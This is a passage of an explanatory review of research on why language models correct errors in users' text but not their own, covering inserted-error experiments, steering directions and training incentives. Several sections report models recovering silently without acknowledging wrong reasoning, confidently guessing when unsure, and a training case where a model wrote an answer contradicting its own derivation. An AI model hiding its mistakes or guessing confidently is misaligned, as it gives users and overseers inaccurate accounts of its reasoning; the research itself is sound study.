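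Models often recover from an error inserted into their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes reasoning traces that reached the right answer, makes one step wrong, and lets the model continue from there. In 27% of cases the model corrected the error, and in 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. In the remaining 28% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. These figures depend on how cases are classified, and a simpler rule-based method put the last one at 43%. The experiment used only questions the model had already answered correctly, so it probably overstates how well models recover from errors on problems that are hard for them.

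A model's own text can also pull it away from an earlier choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that interrupted an agent's reasoning and added a sentence that began "Wait, I should double-check this" and named the agent's second choice as the correct move. When the agent had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, it switched to the named move every time. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A comparison with neutral sentences of a similar form suggested that the content of the added sentence explained most of the effect. The agent evidently followed the latest statement about the right move rather than staying with its first choice. This suggests that a correction can be very effective once it is in the text, but in ordinary generation the model has to write the correction itself.

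### Attention heads that copy false labels

These experiments measure how earlier text changes a model's output. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examined how this happens inside the network, using older models that classified short texts after seeing a series of worked examples. In one condition, every example was mislabeled, with the labels swapped consistently.

The logit lens converts the hidden states of intermediate layers into predictions using the model's own final step. Unlike a probe, it needs no extra training, so it reads only information already in the form the model uses for its output. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this method showed similar accuracy in the early layers whether the examples in the prompt had right or wrong labels. After about layer 13, accuracy kept improving with right labels and fell with wrong ones. With wrong labels,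 the full model was right 37.4% of the time on average, and switching off all layers after the 16th raised this to 47.7%.

Each attention layer contains several *heads*, and each head selects which earlier tokens to draw on. Halawi and colleagues found heads in late layers that selected the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current text and made the model more likely to repeat those labels. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed on average 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correctly and incorrectly labeled examples, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads had little effect.

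In this case, intermediate layers favoured a better answer than the one the model gave, and particular components overrode it. The same could happen when a reasoning model copies its own "14". But the evidence is limited. Switching off late layers raised accuracy by less than 3 points in GPT-2 XL and by less than 1 in GPT-NeoX. The false labels also came from the prompt, and a model that sees 40 examples with swapped labels could reasonably infer that it should swap them.

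### Planted falsehoods in two kinds of network

If copying through attention is important, a network without attention should repeat false context less often. Sadi and colleagues tested this in a study separate from their experiment on replacing wrong facts. They compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models trained on the same text. Mamba models are state-space models, which carry information forward in a fixed-size running summary instead of looking back at each earlier token.

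The researchers wrote short texts that contained one false statement, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among unrelated true ones, then asked the models about that fact. They wrote six versions of the text for each of 111 facts, giving 666 items per model. As a control, they repeated the comparison using only the longer texts and only the facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without any text.

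| Model sizes (attention / state-space) | Attention: falsehood repeated | State-space: falsehood repeated | Known facts: attention | Known facts: state-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 of 666 | 427 of 666 | 80 of 87 | 28 of 87 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 of 666 | 542 of 666 | 73 of 78 | 40 of 78 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 of 666 | 186 of 666 | 235 of 243 | 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 of 666 | 566 of 666 | 264 of 279 | 210 of 279 |

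The attention models repeated the falsehood more often in all four pairs, even when they knew the right answer. Sadi and colleagues didn't interpret a fifth, smaller pair because it often failed to read the text at all. The two largest models each got only 3 of 200 right on a different set of hard factual questions, where they had no text to copy from. The difference therefore seems to lie in how the models use their context.

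The state-space models may be worse at finding the planted line. When a text stated a true fact that the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model hadn't learned, the model usually found it, which is some evidence against this explanation, but there were only eight such facts. Sadi and colleagues also say that the two families differ in more than attention, so they attribute the effect to the type of network as a whole.

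The larger problem is that the prompt contained two worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text, so a model that answered Sydney rather than Canberra was doing as instructed. The experiment is good evidence that attention models defer strongly to their context, but weak evidence that they do so without such instructions. The falsehoods also came from the researchers rather than the models.

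### A direction for earlier answers

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, comes closer to a model's own text. The study, published in November, looks at how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question affects its answer to another question about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer, and measured how far this shifted the second. The effect, called the *coupling*, is

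coupling = log-odds of Yes after a first Yes − log-odds of Yes after a first No

If the model gives the second "Yes" a probability of 80% after a first "Yes" and 50% after a first "No", the log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so the coupling is 1.39. The two conversations differ in a single token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

Armstrong tested 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 3,600 pairs of questions. For each question, subtracting the hidden state at "No" from the hidden state at "Yes" gives a direction. Averaging these over many questions gives one shared direction per model, g. Armstrong then removed the variation along g during generation, across a band of layers:

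h′ = h − ((h · g) − m)g

Here h · g measures how far the hidden state h lies along g, and m is its average in ordinary text. The change sets this value to m for every hidden state and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. After the change, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, removing a random direction instead left between 75% and 106%.

One direction therefore carries most of the influence of the first answer, at least in this task. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, though, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for more than half of the pairs, so the influence isn't simply a tendency to repeat. Some of this could be sensible, because a model that has called chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. But logic can't be the whole explanation, because in one 4-billion-parameter model, changing the system prompt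 raised the share of pairs with a positive coupling from 12% to 81% with the same questions.

The direction may also represent more than the earlier answer. When Armstrong removed it everywhere except at the first token, general performance barely changed in most models. But three small models changed 22% to 40% of their answers to single questions, with no earlier answer to influence them. Armstrong concludes that the direction represents part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. Removing a random direction is a weak control for this, since it would hardly affect that tendency.

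These are short judgements about foods, animals, activities and social groups, not steps in a calculation. Many have no clearly right answer, so the experiment can't show whether a model would keep a claim that its hidden states represent as wrong. Armstrong also switched off thinking in the models that have it, and inserted the first answers instead of letting the models generate them. A comparable test for the pens problem would be to look for a direction that separates traces containing "3 × 4 = 14" from traces containing "3 × 4 = 12", remove it, and check whether the model still subtracts 2 from 14. It might well, because the 14 would still be in the text and available to attention.

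Armstrong always placed the first answer in the model's own turn, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a claim being in the context from the effect of the model having made it. The same "Yes" in a user's turn might have had as much influence, or much less.

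## Errors that models correct in a user's text but not in their own

In early studies of self-correction, researchers asked a model to review an answer it had just given, without telling it whether the answer was right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that these reviews usually lowered accuracy. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right, accuracy instead rose to 97.5%.

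GPT-4's first answers were mostly right, so even a fairly good reviewer could have lowered its score by changing correct answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Since then, developers have trained reasoning models that check their work as they write. Researchers have also found that ordinary models correct many mistakes when the text appears to come from someone else, so poor judgement can't be the whole explanation.

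### The same error in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, with markers that show whether the user or the model wrote each one. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error in either the user's turn or the model's. The simplest example asks what 1 + 1 is and uses the error "The answer is 3." The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was at the start of its own turn, it ended the turn without adding anything.

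Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

A model "corrects" an error here if it reaches the right final answer despite the error. If it corrects 20% of errors in its own turn and 60% of the same errors in the user's turn, its blind spot is 1 − 20/60, or 67%. A blind spot of zero means that the model corrects errors equally often in both turns.

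Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that had no reasoning training or had their thinking mode switched off. The tests used three sets of errors: 286 wrong answers to trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes from other language models' solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5%.

| Errors | Right answer, error in user's turn | Right answer, error in model's turn | Same, with "Wait" added |
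|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with thinking off corrected 0.4%. Tsui also tested two closed models, both now well behind the leading ones. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was the user's, but only 42.7% when the error was in its own turn.

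Tsui inserts errors instead of waiting for models to make them, because a model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may not know it is wrong. If a model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's text but not in its own, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

The comparison changes the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. After a user's message, the model has to write a reply and can start the problem again from the beginning, but after "The answer is 3." in its own turn, the answer already looks complete and the model can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. Some of the 64.5% may therefore come from the fresh start a new turn gives.

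### What "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy across the three sets rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model in the same family. Most of the models could evidently correct errors in their own turn once something prompted them to. Tsui attributes their failure to do so unprompted to fine-tuning data that contain hardly any corrections.

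This result may not hold outside the benchmark. "Wait" keeps the model from stopping and also suggests that something is wrong, which is true of every test item. In ordinary reasoning most steps are correct, and the same word could lead a model to abandon a correct answer, as the reviews did in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

### A direction for conversational role

To find out what differs inside the model, Tsui recorded hidden states at the last token of the error in both conditions and averaged the difference:

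d = average of (h with the error in the model's turn − h with the error in the user's turn)

The text of the error is the same in the user's turn and the model's turn, so d should mostly reflect which turn the error appears in. Tsui then put errors in the model's turn and subtracted a multiple of d from the hidden state at that one token, in one layer. This moves the state towards what it would have been if the error were in a user's message.

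On the school problems, Llama 3.1 8B normally recovered from 1.9% of the errors in its own turn. Subtracting three times the direction d raised this rate to 25.8%, and subtracting five times d raised it to 31.4%. A random direction of the same size left the rate below 3%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest setting raised recovery from 19.0% to 60.8%, compared with 19.2% for the random direction. Both models still recovered less often than they did from a user's errors, where the rate was 65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen. Although d came from the school problems, it also helped both models on the harder ones.

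Results on the trivial questions were less consistent. In Qwen, whose blind spot on these questions was small, steering the opposite way at full strength worked slightly better than steering the intended way. Llama's recovery rose from 13.6% to 48.6%, then fell to 27.3% at full strength. At that setting, Llama also sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting the error. The direction may therefore work partly by making the model begin a new reply, which would fit the fresh-start explanation just as well as one based on who wrote the error.

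Other evidence indicates that models represent conversational role in a way researchers can steer. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) contrasted a model's representations of the user's and the assistant's perspectives on the same dialogue. Steering towards the user's perspective made the model behave more like a user, although it could exaggerate that behaviour. They studied simulated users rather than errors, so their results support the existence of a role direction but don't show that it affects correction.

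"Wait" seems to work differently from steering. It moved hidden states along d by only 0.09 times d's length in Llama and 0.01 times in Qwen, yet it produced more corrections than steering did. Tsui concludes that at least two nearly independent mechanisms can trigger a correction. Because d marks the role of the text rather than the presence of an error, these experiments don't show whether a model's error signal is weaker in its own turn or equally strong but unused.

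### Naming an error and working around it

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, come closer to separating the effect of the role from that of the fresh start. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own notes on a problem, and kept only the cases where the model didn't correct it in the next two turns. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they also placed a copy of the claim just before this request, as a user message, a calculator output or a system message labelled as memory. Every condition had the same request and a new turn, so only the extra copy differed.

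In 10 of 12 combinations, drawn from nine models and three kinds of problem, models explicitly rejected the claim more often with the extra copy, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 16.7% of wrong arithmetic claims after the request alone, 43.3% when the user's message repeated the claim, and 70.0% when the memory message did. For Llama 3.3 70B, the three rates were 0%, 60.0% and 86.7%. Each rate is based on only 30 problems, but the differences are large.

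Repetition doesn't explain the effect, because the rate was only 23.3% when the second copy was in Qwen's own notes, at the same position as the memory message. The wording of the label mattered a great deal. A system message with a nonsense label in place of "memory" gave 30.0%, no better than the 33.3% from putting the claim in plain brackets. So the system role alone did very little for Qwen, and the improvement came from a label that presented the claim as coming from a recognisable source.

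These rates count only answers that name the wrong claim and reject it. When Chen and colleagues scored the final answers instead, most of the difference disappeared. After the request alone, Qwen had the right answer in 76.7% of cases and Llama in 70.0%. The extra copies changed these figures by −13 to +17 points, with no statistically significant changes. The models had usually recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. Chen and colleagues think the models lack "addressability", the ability to pick out one claim in their own reasoning as something they can reject.

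Tsui measured final answers and found a large gap when the model could end its turn. The two large models in Chen and colleagues' analysis were given a new turn and asked to check, and they mostly reached the right answer even though the error was still in their own notes. Much of the blind spot Tsui found may therefore depend on whether anything prompts the model to go over the problem again.

Another test by Chen and colleagues points the other way. On problems that Qwen had solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim 83.3% of the time when the claim came from its own notes, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. The source of the claim therefore affected Qwen's answers, not only what it mentioned. The effect also depended on the prompt, since one sentence telling Qwen to treat the memory as true raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%. In terms of the earlier Bayes' rule calculation,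 the source of a claim seems to affect how much evidence the model needs to reject it.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the difference in Qwen's hidden states. They used a probe on the final layer's hidden states, averaged over the last part of the prompt, to predict whether Qwen would name the error. The probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They had no access to the other layers, so the internal cause is unresolved.

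Older models also recovered from errors, both with and without saying so. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, took correct worked solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed one number and let each model continue. All three recovered more often when the number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often when the changed number was one it only had to copy from earlier text, and least often when the wrong result of a calculation appeared twice.

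In another condition, Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters before the error with random ones. All three models recovered more often, even though the typos didn't affect the mathematics. This fits the idea that models normally rely on stated results, but less so when the text looks careless. In the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, however, a record of wrong answers led to more wrong answers, so signs of carelessness don't always affect a model the same way. The typos made GPT-4 correct errors openly more often and silently less often, and had the opposite effect on Claude. Yee and colleagues take such differences as evidence that open and silent recoveries have separate mechanisms.

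### Right answers after wrong traces

Reasoning models can often recover from errors without acknowledging them. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a reasoning trace, ending with an arithmetic mistake. They placed this text at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces.

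In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32B model continued from there, found 10 eggs left to sell, and ended its thinking with $20. In its answer to the user, it then added 3 and 4 to get 7 and reached the correct answer of $18, but never mentioned that its thinking had been wrong.

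On school mathematics, the R1 models recovered silently, leaving the error in the trace, in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the trace in fewer than 6%. On a harder set, they recovered silently in 41% to 59% of cases. The tendency to leave the trace wrong isn't common to all reasoning models. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of the harder ones, and recovered silently in 20.1% of the school problems.

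A model might recover like this because it has memorised the answers to a public benchmark. Phan and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-5 rewrite the school problems with new numbers, names and settings. The R1 models still recovered silently in 69% to 72% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 49%, so memorisation is a poor explanation.

The model could also ignore the trace and solve the problem again when it writes the final answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question, leaving the model only the trace. The R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of the school problems. When the researchers instead made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", they recovered in 32% to 63%.

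Neither control rules out a fresh calculation. In the ducks example, the trace contains the 16, the 3, the 4 and the $2, so a model can redo the calculation without seeing the question. The results therefore show that the models can recover without the question, but not that they detected the mistake. When the researchers ended the thinking right after the error, silent recovery stayed about as high or rose, and was between 67% and 81% on the school problems across all four models. We would expect this if the models redo the calculation when they write the final answer.

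Phan and colleagues argue that the models do detect the error internally. They trained a probe on hidden states from the final answers to separate cases where the model recovered from a corrupted trace from cases where it didn't. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on school problems. But by then the model is writing either the right numbers or the wrong ones, and a probe could pick up that difference. They also derived a steering direction from the recovered cases that improves error detection, which is better evidence that the hidden states contain useful information about errors.

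Whatever the mechanism, the final answer in Phan and colleagues' experiment resembles the new turn in Tsui's and the requested audit in Chen and colleagues'. In all three, the model often gets the calculation right when it begins a new passage, although it had left the same error uncorrected, or would have, while continuing the old one. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, the error is attributed to the model throughout and no user message intervenes, so a fresh start can help even when the role stays the same. Adding "Wait" right after the inserted error reduced silent recovery on the school problems, for example from 55% to 22% in the 8B model. Phan and colleagues attribute this drop to the model fixing the error in the trace instead.

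### Errors that models make themselves

Models do much worse at correcting their own mistakes. Tsui collected wrong solutions from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and showed each model its own solutions as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

When the text containing the mistake was in the user's turn, Qwen2.5 7B got the right answer for 57.6% of the other models' mistakes in the harder mathematics set, but for only 6.4% of its own mistakes in ProcessBench. Part of the gap is due to the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, but without that benchmark's two hardest sources, the figure for Qwen's own mistakes was still only 12.5%.

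The blind-spot formula is not useful for these errors. The researchers selected them because the model had left them uncorrected, so the probability of a correction in the model's turn is zero by construction. The formula would therefore give a blind spot of 100% even if the model corrected only one in a thousand of them in the user's turn.

Tsui calls the 4.3% to 10.8% a lower bound on the errors that models had the knowledge to catch. A model may recognise that a solution is wrong but fail to find the right answer, and the figure leaves out such cases. But the figure could also overstate recognition, because a model that tries a problem again will sometimes succeed by chance, without noticing an error in the first attempt. Asking each question again without showing the model the wrong solution would show how often this happens.

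Phan and colleagues also ran their models without inserted errors and again compared the conclusion of the trace with the final answer. They report that the 8B model recovered in 1.9% of all school problems. Its trace was wrong in 17.5% of them, so it recovered from about 11% of its wrong traces. The last column of this table shows this share for every model.

| Model | Silent recovery after an inserted error | Own wrong traces, share of all problems | Own wrong traces with a right final answer |
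|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | 55.1% | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| R1 14B | 77.4% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| R1 32B | 74.0% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 4.1% | 4.9% |

The last column is based on few cases, especially for the stronger models, and the first is a share of all problems with an inserted error. Even so, the drop is too large to be an artifact of the calculation. On the harder set, two of the four models never recovered from their own wrong traces. Two studies with different models and methods both found that models recovered from roughly one in ten of their own errors or fewer.

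### Why inserted errors give higher numbers

Selection is probably the main reason models correct errors in a user's text but not in their own. Suppose a model can solve 90 of 100 problems. If researchers insert an error into a solution to each problem, the model can correct 90 of them. If it makes its own errors only on the 10 problems it can't solve, it can correct none of them. Its tendency to attempt corrections could be the same in both cases.

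The 64.5% is therefore a good measure of how much correction ability models lose when an error they can fix is in their own turn, but it doesn't measure how many of their everyday errors are of that kind. On the evidence so far, moving a small model's own errors into the user's turn would let it correct about one in ten of them, and it may lack the knowledge to correct most of the others.

An inserted error may also be easier for a model to notice. A model that would never write 3 + 4 = 6 gives the 6 a very low probability, which could itself serve as a warning. The model's own mistakes come from its own probabilities, and it makes some of them every time. Tan and colleagues found that these consistent mistakes were the hardest to detect with probes.

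Models struggle to recognise whole wrong solutions even in someone else's text. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave R1 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters several kinds of bad reasoning, first as text to judge and then as part of their own thinking. The models mostly recognised reasoning about an unrelated question as unhelpful, but often continued it when it was in their own thinking, so they failed to act on something they could detect. They struggled both to recognise wrong solutions from a smaller model and to recover from them, and they were much worse at judging those solutions than at solving the same problems from scratch.

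The judging task may understate the models' ability, because its instructions told them not to use the simplest way to check a solution, which is to solve the problem themselves. When a wrong solution was in the models' thinking, adding "But wait, let me think again" after it raised accuracy a great deal, but still left it far below what the models achieved without the wrong solution.

Tsui found that the blind spots of reasoning models were mostly small and sometimes negative. But the blind spot is a ratio, so it can be close to zero in a model that corrects few errors anywhere. On the harder mathematics set, the 8B R1 model was right 49.1% of the time with the error in the user's turn and 48.9% with the error in its own, so its blind spot was small even though it failed on about half of the problems in both cases.

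A fairer test would use a model's own errors on problems it can usually solve. Researchers could collect the failed traces from problems that a model gets right in nine attempts out of ten, then show it each trace once in the user's turn and once in its own, with the same request to continue or check. With a probe on the same traces, they could also see whether the error signal is as strong when the text is presented as the model's own.

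## What training rewards and what it leaves out

Tsui blames the self-correction blind spot on training examples that rarely show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reward a model for matching text, so it learns to correct mistakes about as often as corrections appear in that text. But reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can strengthen self-correction even though it is rare in human writing, provided the model sometimes does it.

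### Learning from text without visible mistakes

In pretraining, the model's loss on each token is

loss = −log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The formula takes no account of whether the text is true. Suppose many training passages contain a slip like "3 × 4 = 14", and a share q of them go on to correct it. If the model gives a correction the probability p, its average loss on that choice is

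−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = q. If 2 in 100 writers correct the slip on the page, a perfectly trained model corrects it 2% of the time, and a model that always takes the most probable continuation never does. Both rates would be the same even if a hidden state marked the 14 as wrong.

Ye and colleagues suspect that q is very low, since people who notice a mistake in an article usually delete it before anyone reads it. They didn't count corrections in web text, though, and forum threads and speech transcripts must contain some.

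Pretraining can still reward a model for detecting errors, because errors suggest a careless writer, which helps predict later text. The model may not need to see errors in training to learn to detect them. In the correct solutions that Ye and colleagues used, knowing which quantities could already be calculated helped the model predict the next step. The same information could reveal a step taken too early. So this training could produce an error signal without teaching the model to retract errors.

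A theoretical result explains why pretrained models make errors in the first place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors. They then turn the model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and test it on an equal mix of valid texts and random errors. They prove that

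error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the training data are correct.

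The classifier in this proof uses the model's output probabilities, so it could do badly on texts that a probe on the hidden states separates well. But the main examples are arbitrary facts, and a probe couldn't detect a birthday the model never learned. The result also treats each response as a whole, so it does little to explain why a model continues after a wrong step.

### Fine-tuning on finished answers

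Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to examples of good responses. Tsui counted how often seven correction markers ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") appear in eight datasets that developers use at this stage. The table gives the number of markers per example.

| Dataset | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary datasets, including OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 | 2 |
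| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 170 | 278 | 326 |

Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3 contain traces written by reasoning models. Tsui argues that the people who write and rate ordinary examples prefer polished answers, and that synthetic examples reflect the same preference because they ultimately derive from human ones.

The difference is so large that it must be partly real, but the counts exaggerate it. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so they would contain more of almost any common word. "But" and "However" often introduce a contrast rather than a correction. s1K-1.1, a small dataset made for training reasoning models, also has a median of zero, but Tsui's comparison between ordinary and reasoning data leaves it out of both groups.

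The lack of correction markers also doesn't explain by itself why models correct users but not themselves. Models in Tsui's tests wrote 179.5% more of these markers on school mathematics when the error was in the user's turn than when it was in their own, and 73.6% more on the harder problems. If ordinary datasets contain almost no correction markers, they can't contain many examples of models using them to correct users either. The difference may have more to do with what usually follows each kind of text in training. A user's message is followed by a helpful reply, which can include working out the right answer, while "The answer is 3." in the model's turn is often followed by the token that ends the turn.

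Qwen3 models, which use the same weights with thinking on or off, give more direct evidence that training can tie correction to a particular setting. With thinking off and the error in its own turn, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time, averaged over Tsui's three test sets. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, and turning thinking on raised it to 84.3%. Qwen3-32B went from 4.5% to 79.3% with "Wait" and 89.4% with thinking. The models could apparently correct errors in both modes, but with thinking off they seldom started to without "Wait".

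### Why a guess scores better than an admission

Developers also judge models by benchmarks, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues point out that answering "I don't know" is never the best choice under this kind of grading. They compare a model that always signals uncertainty correctly with an otherwise similar one that guesses whenever it is unsure. The second scores higher, although it makes more false claims. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked use this all-or-nothing grading.

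They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being right would lose 1 point on average. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

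This argument about incentives does not test whether such grading changes models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, is consistent with the argument. It describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was also more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims. More frequent guessing would produce this pattern, but making more claims per answer might too.

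The argument only partly applies to single steps. After "3 × 4 = 14", the model can continue to 12, go back and reach 10, or stop and report that something is wrong. Going back scores 1, and the other two options score 0. All-or-nothing grading therefore favours correcting the mistake over building on it, so it can't explain why a model fails to fix an error it could fix.

The explanation based on training rewards works better for errors the model can't repair. On the hard problems that Subhnil and colleagues studied, fewer than half of the wrong traces had ever been recoverable. A model with a 3% chance of reaching the right answer by continuing scores higher on average than if it stops and says it is stuck. This could help explain why models finish such traces with a definite answer, and why they give so little warning when their hidden states predict failure.

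### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning often uses the same all-or-nothing score as a training signal. In a simple version, the change to the model's parameters is proportional to

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}), summed over all tokens in the trace

R is the reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The baseline b is the average reward for attempts at the problem, and the gradient, ∇, gives the direction to change the parameters to make each token more likely. Every token in a trace gets the same weight, R − b, whether or not its step was right.

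Suppose the model solves the pens problem in six of ten attempts, so b is 0.6. One successful trace reads "3 × 4 = 14. Wait, 3 × 4 is 12. 12 − 2 = 10." All its tokens get a weight of +0.4, including the wrong 14. Another trace subtracts 2 from 14 to get 12, but the model then gives 10 as its final answer, like the silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues observed. Because the reward is based on the final answer, every token in this trace also gets +0.4, so training reinforces both the mistake and the model's failure to mention it.

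Over many attempts, though, training does penalise wrong steps that make failure more likely. The average weight on a step is the chance of a right answer after that step, minus b. At the first cliff token in Llama 3.1 8B's wrong traces, the chance of success fell from 60% to 23%. If 60% were also the average for the problem, the token's average weight would be 0.23 − 0.60 = −0.37. Training rewards successful corrections in the same way. In the Qwen3-4B trace where "But wait" led to a correct answer, a reward on the final answer would strongly favour those words.

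The reward can strengthen a correction only if the model writes one during training. If a model corrected this kind of error once in 10,000 attempts, and training used 16 attempts per problem, only about one problem in 600 would produce a correction. Reinforcement learning would then have few corrections to reward, unless earlier training had made them more common. Tsui credits reinforcement learning with encouraging varied reasoning that includes errors and corrections, and cites the many markers in reasoning models' traces as evidence. Kumar and colleagues trained directly for self-correction with a method called SCoRe, but Tsui notes that such work doesn't explain what drives the improvement.

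Rewarding results could even teach a model to ignore a fairly good error signal. Suppose a model takes 1,000 steps, 950 right and 50 wrong, and the signal flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the right ones, which gives it an AUROC of 0.85. It flags 40 wrong steps and 95 right ones. If reworking the flagged steps repairs half of the wrong ones but spoils a quarter of the right ones, the model fixes 20 errors and adds about 24. These numbers are invented, but the reviews that Huang and colleagues tested lowered accuracy in a similar way. Whether acting on the signal helps depends on its AUROC, how common errors are, and how well the model can repair them.

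### When training rewards the wrong answer

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an unusual case of a model writing an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls *answer thrashing*. In one transcript, it was finding the area S of a triangle and correctly reached −½S = −12, so S is 24. It wrote 48 instead, worked out 24 again, and wrote 48 again. It also wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Its response to the user correctly derived 24 and then gave 48 as the final answer.

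The answer key for this problem was wrong, and training had given the model a higher reward for 48. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it, and found that a "say 48" feature was already active while the model read the problem. A second tool, which describes hidden states in words, gave a similar result for a token in the problem statement. The model seems to have memorised 48 as the answer to this problem, independently of any working.

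Rewarding the final answer could easily produce this. No correct derivation leads to 48, but a trace that derives 24 and then writes 48 still receives the reward. Training would then strengthen the link between the problem and 48 without making the reasoning that leads to 24 any less likely.

Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general, and not only mislabelled rewards, can cause answer thrashing. It revised its earlier explanation in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, after finding the same behaviour with other kinds of text, such as variable names in code. In most cases, the model recovered and gave the right output, though it sometimes returned something like an empty list instead. Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, and doesn't expect much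 of it in ordinary use.

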